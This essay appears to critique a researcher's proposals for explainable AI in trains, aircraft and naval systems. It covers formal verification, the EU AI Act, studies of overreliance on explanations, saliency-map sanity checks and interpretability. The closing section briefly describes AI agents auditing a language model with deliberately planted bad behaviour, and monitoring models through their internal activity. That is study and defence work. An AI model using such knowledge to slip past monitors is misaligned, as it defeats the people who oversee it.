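d = 5 + 3 × max(0, 2s − 3.5) − max(0, s − 0.5)

The network estimates a stopping distance of 450 metres at a speed of 1, 400 metres at 1.5 and 500 metres at 2. It therefore predicts that an aircraft will stop in a shorter distance at 1.5 than at 1, an error that tests only at speeds 1 and 2 would miss.

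Verification software does not depend on the choice of test points. Each "max" is either zero or a straight line, so the network consists of straight pieces. Between speeds of 1 and 1.75, the first "max" is zero and the estimate falls as speed rises. Above 1.75, the estimate rises with speed. The software can check every piece and report the exact range in which the rule fails. The engineers can then repair the network or forbid its use in that range, without anyone having to explain a single estimate to a pilot.

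The method is hard to scale because a network with n such units can have up to 2<sup>n</sup> combinations of zeros and lines, so the software needs clever ways to rule out most of them. Terrier reports this problem for ACAS-Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, but he is optimistic about the method. He recalls that in 1979 prominent computer scientists thought that verifying ordinary programs was bound to fail, yet certification processes in aviation, rail and nuclear power now recommend it. His colleagues at CEA used formal methods to prove that a system for monitoring the anchor lines of offshore drilling platforms met its specification within a defined operating domain and withstood realistic disturbances to its inputs.

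So a component can have strong assurance without an explanation, at least if someone can write down what it should do. That is fairly easy for braking distance, because the rule comes from physics. It is much harder for the train's network, because no formula over pixels defines a person, so nobody can prove that the network detects every person. Engineers can still prove that a label stays the same when an image becomes slightly brighter or darker. But a network that mistakes a fallen tree for harmless vegetation could pass this test by making the same mistake at every level of brightness.

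Explanations can help reveal faults that nobody thought to check for. Lécué and colleagues describe a network that predicted whether a molecule would bind to a site on DNA. Feature attribution gave identical scores to some atoms that were connected differently to the rest of the molecule, which made no chemical sense. The engineers found a bug in the network's design that kept information about chemical bonds from affecting the prediction. A proof could also have exposed the bug, but only if someone had already thought to require that bonds affect the prediction.

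Once engineers have found such a fault, they can write a requirement that rules it out, then test or prove that each later version of the network meets it. An authority can rely on that test or proof even if the explanation that prompted it was rough. Explanations are weaker evidence that a network has no faults. If engineers examine a few hundred explanations and find nothing odd, the network may still have faults in cases they did not examine, or faults that the explanation method cannot show. Testing has the same weakness, but engineers can use test results to estimate a failure rate for the conditions they sampled.

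### The EU AI Act

European law requires a form of explanation for some systems. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk AI to make it transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people can oversee such a system, including by overriding it. The Act also sets requirements for data, records, accuracy and robustness, so an explanation alone would not satisfy it. The Act does not require a particular technique, such as Shapley values.

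The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In June 2026, EUbusiness reported that the EU Council had approved an amendment to the Act (*Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*). The amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

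Civil aircraft and trains are another exception. The Act leaves them mainly to the laws of their own industries, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. For aviation, EASA responded with a 2025 proposal, which it presents as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI based on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore meet the Act's demand for transparency mostly through aviation rules that are still in draft.

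Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI that organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever the supplier is. The Act would therefore not require explanations from a mine detector like the one in Lécué's talk if only a navy used it. The navy could still demand explanations in its contract, or a military authority could require them for approval. A civilian version of the same detector would not be exempt.

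## Do explanations lead people to trust the right outputs?

Lécué predicted that explanations would increase acceptance and user trust, but trust is justified only if people accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones. Researchers call this appropriate reliance, and call accepting wrong outputs overreliance.

Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and an operator who sees no explanations accepts every output. With either persuasive or revealing explanations, the operator accepts 95% of the right outputs. The operator also accepts 90% of the wrong outputs when the explanations are persuasive, but only 30% when they are revealing.

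| | No explanations | Persuasive explanations | Revealing explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 90 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| All outputs accepted | 100 | 94.5 | 88.5 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are right | 90% | 90.5% | 96.6% |

With the persuasive explanations, the operator still acts on nine of the ten wrong outputs, and now also rejects four or five right ones. The revealing explanations reduce the number of wrong outputs the operator acts on to three, by making the operator accept outputs less often. A company that judged explanations by how often operators accepted the outputs would choose the persuasive ones.

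The general rule is

odds that an accepted output is right = [p / (1 − p)] × [a / w]

Here p is the share of outputs that are right, and a and w are the shares of right and wrong outputs that the operator accepts. The odds that an output is right start at 9 to 1. Among accepted outputs, persuasive explanations raise the odds to 9.5 to 1, and revealing ones raise them to 28.5 to 1. If an explanation raises a and w in the same proportion, the operator accepts more outputs but the odds don't change.

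Most research on explanation and trust does not measure a and w. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust, which supports Lécué's prediction only weakly. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. An operator given persuasive explanations might well report more trust than one given revealing explanations.

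### Explanations that do not match the model

An explanation may fail to reveal mistakes because it does not describe what the model did. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made an early and forceful version of this criticism in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She treats a post-hoc explanation as a second model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, but if the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user cannot tell which.

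This argument works best against a simple model that stands in for the whole of a complex one. An explanation of a single prediction can be exact without replacing the model. For example, the small braking network described earlier reduces to d = 5.5 − s for speeds between 1 and 1.75. Within that range, an exact explanation is that each extra 0.1 of speed shortens the estimate by 10 metres, and an engineer told this would notice the fault at once. In a large image network, however, the range over which such a simple explanation holds can be tiny.

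Rudin also shows that an explanation can match a model's predictions and still give the wrong reason. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's predictions that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a program that used only those two could produce the same pattern. Lécué and Wu's explanation of the cancer prediction has a similar weakness, because it drew on patients who may have had no effect on the result.

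Rudin proposes training an interpretable model from the start instead. Three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed data set. Her team improved performance more by reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting them.

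These examples have meaningful inputs, such as a person's age. Some of Lécué's industrial cases do too, including contract risk and expense claims, so Rudin's advice applies to them directly. It is harder to apply to a train's vision system, which must recognise a person from pixels. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but expects that engineers can build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. Lécué similarly hopes for neural networks with built-in explanations.

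### Can people use an interpretable model?

Lécué's later research raises a difficulty for Rudin's alternative. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could use logistic regression, one of the simple models that Rudin recommends considering. A logistic model multiplies each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

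The conversion makes it hard to tell from a coefficient how much an input changes a person's risk. In one example, Alice has a 10% risk of a bad outcome and Bob has a 25% risk. An input with a coefficient of 1.61 rises by one unit for both of them, which multiplies their odds by five. Alice's risk rises to about 36% and Bob's to about 63%. If the model counts anyone at 50% or more as high-risk, this change moves Bob into that group but not Alice.

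Dervovic and colleagues sent a questionnaire to AI researchers and practitioners at J.P. Morgan and analysed the answers of 36 of them. Each participant saw the coefficients of a model with two inputs and one of its predictions, and had to say how the prediction would change if one input changed. When asked for the size of the change in logistic models, participants most often answered "don't know" and next most often gave a wrong answer. They mostly answered correctly for simplified versions of the same models, in which a unit of input always adds the same number of percentage points. The simplified models raised the success rate on this task by 23 to 50 percentage points.

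The coefficients of a logistic model are perfectly faithful because they are the model, so the experiment shows that skilled people can misread a faithful explanation. The participants did not know what type of model they were looking at, which made the task harder than it would be for a bank's own analysts. The remedy is also an interpretable model, which fits Rudin's general approach even though it counts against one of her examples.

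That remedy would be risky in a critical system. The simplified model rounds any risk below about 7% down to zero and any above about 93% up to certainty. Dervovic and colleagues warn that it may be unsuitable where the difference between 97% and 99.99% matters. Such differences determine whether a train control or avionics system is safe enough to use.

### Testing whether a heat map depends on the network

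Some explanations of image networks have a more basic fault, which is that they hardly depend on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests for this:

1. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful heat map should change.
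2. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second network to memorise them. This network can only guess when it sees new images, so its heat maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

Guided Backpropagation failed because its map of a photograph of a bird stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomised. The map resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also failed. With two other methods, the bird's outline remained visible after several rounds of randomising, although many scores had changed sign.

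Plain Grad-CAM, which Lécué's team put on the Thales platform, passed both tests. On one measure of visual similarity, though, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network in some way. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the test as a minimum that even the simplest method should meet. Researchers still use it, including on models with built-in explanations. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), randomising the weights of one such image model greatly changed its maps.

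Lécué complains that heat maps capture no meaning, and Rudin gives an example. For one photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

Lécué's own remedy can reveal just as little about the network. In the boat scene, it would give the same explanation for two networks that produced the same labels and scores for different reasons.

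### Acceptance of wrong outputs

An explanation can also do harm by making a wrong answer more convincing. Much of the early research could not detect this because it used AI that was far more accurate than the participants. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help and explanations. The explanations seemed to help, but the AI was more accurate without people, at 87%.

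Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose examples on which the AI and the average person were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument. The researchers paid bonuses for high accuracy, so nobody could earn the most by copying the AI.

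On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. When people saw the AI's answer and confidence score, they were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88%, not a significant difference. Explanations had no significant benefit on the other two tasks either.

The explanations did change what people accepted. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could already see its mistakes.

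Stable average accuracy is poor reassurance for a critical system. If an AI is right 84% of the time, a gain of one percentage point in operators' accuracy when it is right offsets a loss of about five points when it is wrong. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same gain offsets a loss of 99 points, so average accuracy could stay level while operators went from catching every mistake to catching almost none.

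Later reviews have mostly confirmed that explanations add little to AI advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 27 articles on classification tasks. People did better with AI advice and explanations than with no help, but in data from 7,706 participants, they did only slightly better than people who had the AI's advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples, so a platform that offers all of them may not improve users' decisions much.

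There is a more hopeful result about practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies and separated those that told participants the correct answer after each case. They compared each team of a person and an AI with whichever of the two did better alone:

| Conditions with explanations | Team's advantage, in standard deviations | 95% credible interval |
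|---|---|---|
| No feedback on the correct answer | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback on the correct answer | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, but the interval for the second row includes zero, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random. Bansal's participants also learned the correct answer after each case. They beat both the AI and people working alone, but they did just as well with a confidence score as with an explanation.

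Operators of critical systems may get little feedback at work. For example, a crew that steers around a suspected mine may never find out whether it was one. A manufacturer could provide feedback in a simulator, where instructors know the answer and can include many of the system's mistakes. Lécué's paper does not discuss such training, which would strengthen his argument.

Bad explanations can cause harm even when the advice is right. *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), an experiment with 160 people, paired correct advice with incorrect explanations. Participants picked up faulty reasoning from the explanations and were worse at the task once they no longer had the AI's help. An operator who must take over when a system fails would need the skill that such explanations damage.

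### What would help an operator catch a mistake?

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research finding that explanations reduce blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A list of Shapley values rarely does this for an operator with a few seconds to decide, because the operator has no quick way to tell whether the values are reasonable.

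Lécué's mine and hotel examples do better by this standard, because an operator can look for the mooring cable and an auditor can look up the festival. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the AI and its reliability. In these two examples, knowledge graphs mainly encourage people to consider the evidence. This may be the most promising part of his proposal, though he reports no experiment on whether it helps operators catch more mistakes.

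Bansal's results also support Lécué and colleagues' choice to list an uncertainty measure as the explanation for the autonomous train. An accurate confidence score was enough for people to outperform the AI. Bansal's team had to correct the scores for reviews first, because the network's original scores did not match how often it was right.

The experiments are good evidence that explanations do not automatically produce appropriate reliance, but weaker evidence about how large the effect would be in a cockpit. Reviewing beer is very different from operating a train or an aircraft. Trained operators know their task better than people recruited online and may notice mistakes that a novice would miss. But they also work under time pressure and may see a reliable system fail only a few times in a career, which gives them less practice in rejecting its advice.

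### Satisfying a user and informing an engineer

Users' opinions are a poor guide to whether an explanation works. Bansal and colleagues had a team member choose the highlighted phrases for some of the reviews. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw these explanations rated the AI's help useful, against 57% of those who saw only a confidence score, but the first group was not significantly more accurate. At J.P. Morgan, by contrast, participants did far better with the simplified models, but most said that neither type was easier to use.

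An engineer needs an explanation that exposes faults, even if it looks strange. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, so it learned nothing useful about the digits' shapes. Guided Backpropagation still produced a map that marked most of the digit as relevant. A user would probably find the map sensible, but an engineer who relied on it would miss that the network was useless. Experts can be misled too. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to place too much trust in models they might deploy.

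Lécué valued explanation for debugging as well as for acceptance, though the joint slides say it cannot settle every concern. He did not provide a test for each purpose. To test acceptance, a manufacturer could measure how often operators accept right and wrong outputs with and without the explanation. To test debugging, it could plant known faults in a model and count how many of them engineers find.

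### Explaining large neural networks

Researchers at the AI developer Anthropic have tried the second kind of test on language models, which are far larger than the networks in Lécué's examples. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. AI agents investigating a model with planted bad behaviour did better with this tool than without it. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked important findings with other methods.

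No one can yet fully explain such a network. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding these networks, towards research that could help safety within about 18 months. A team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that turn their internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.
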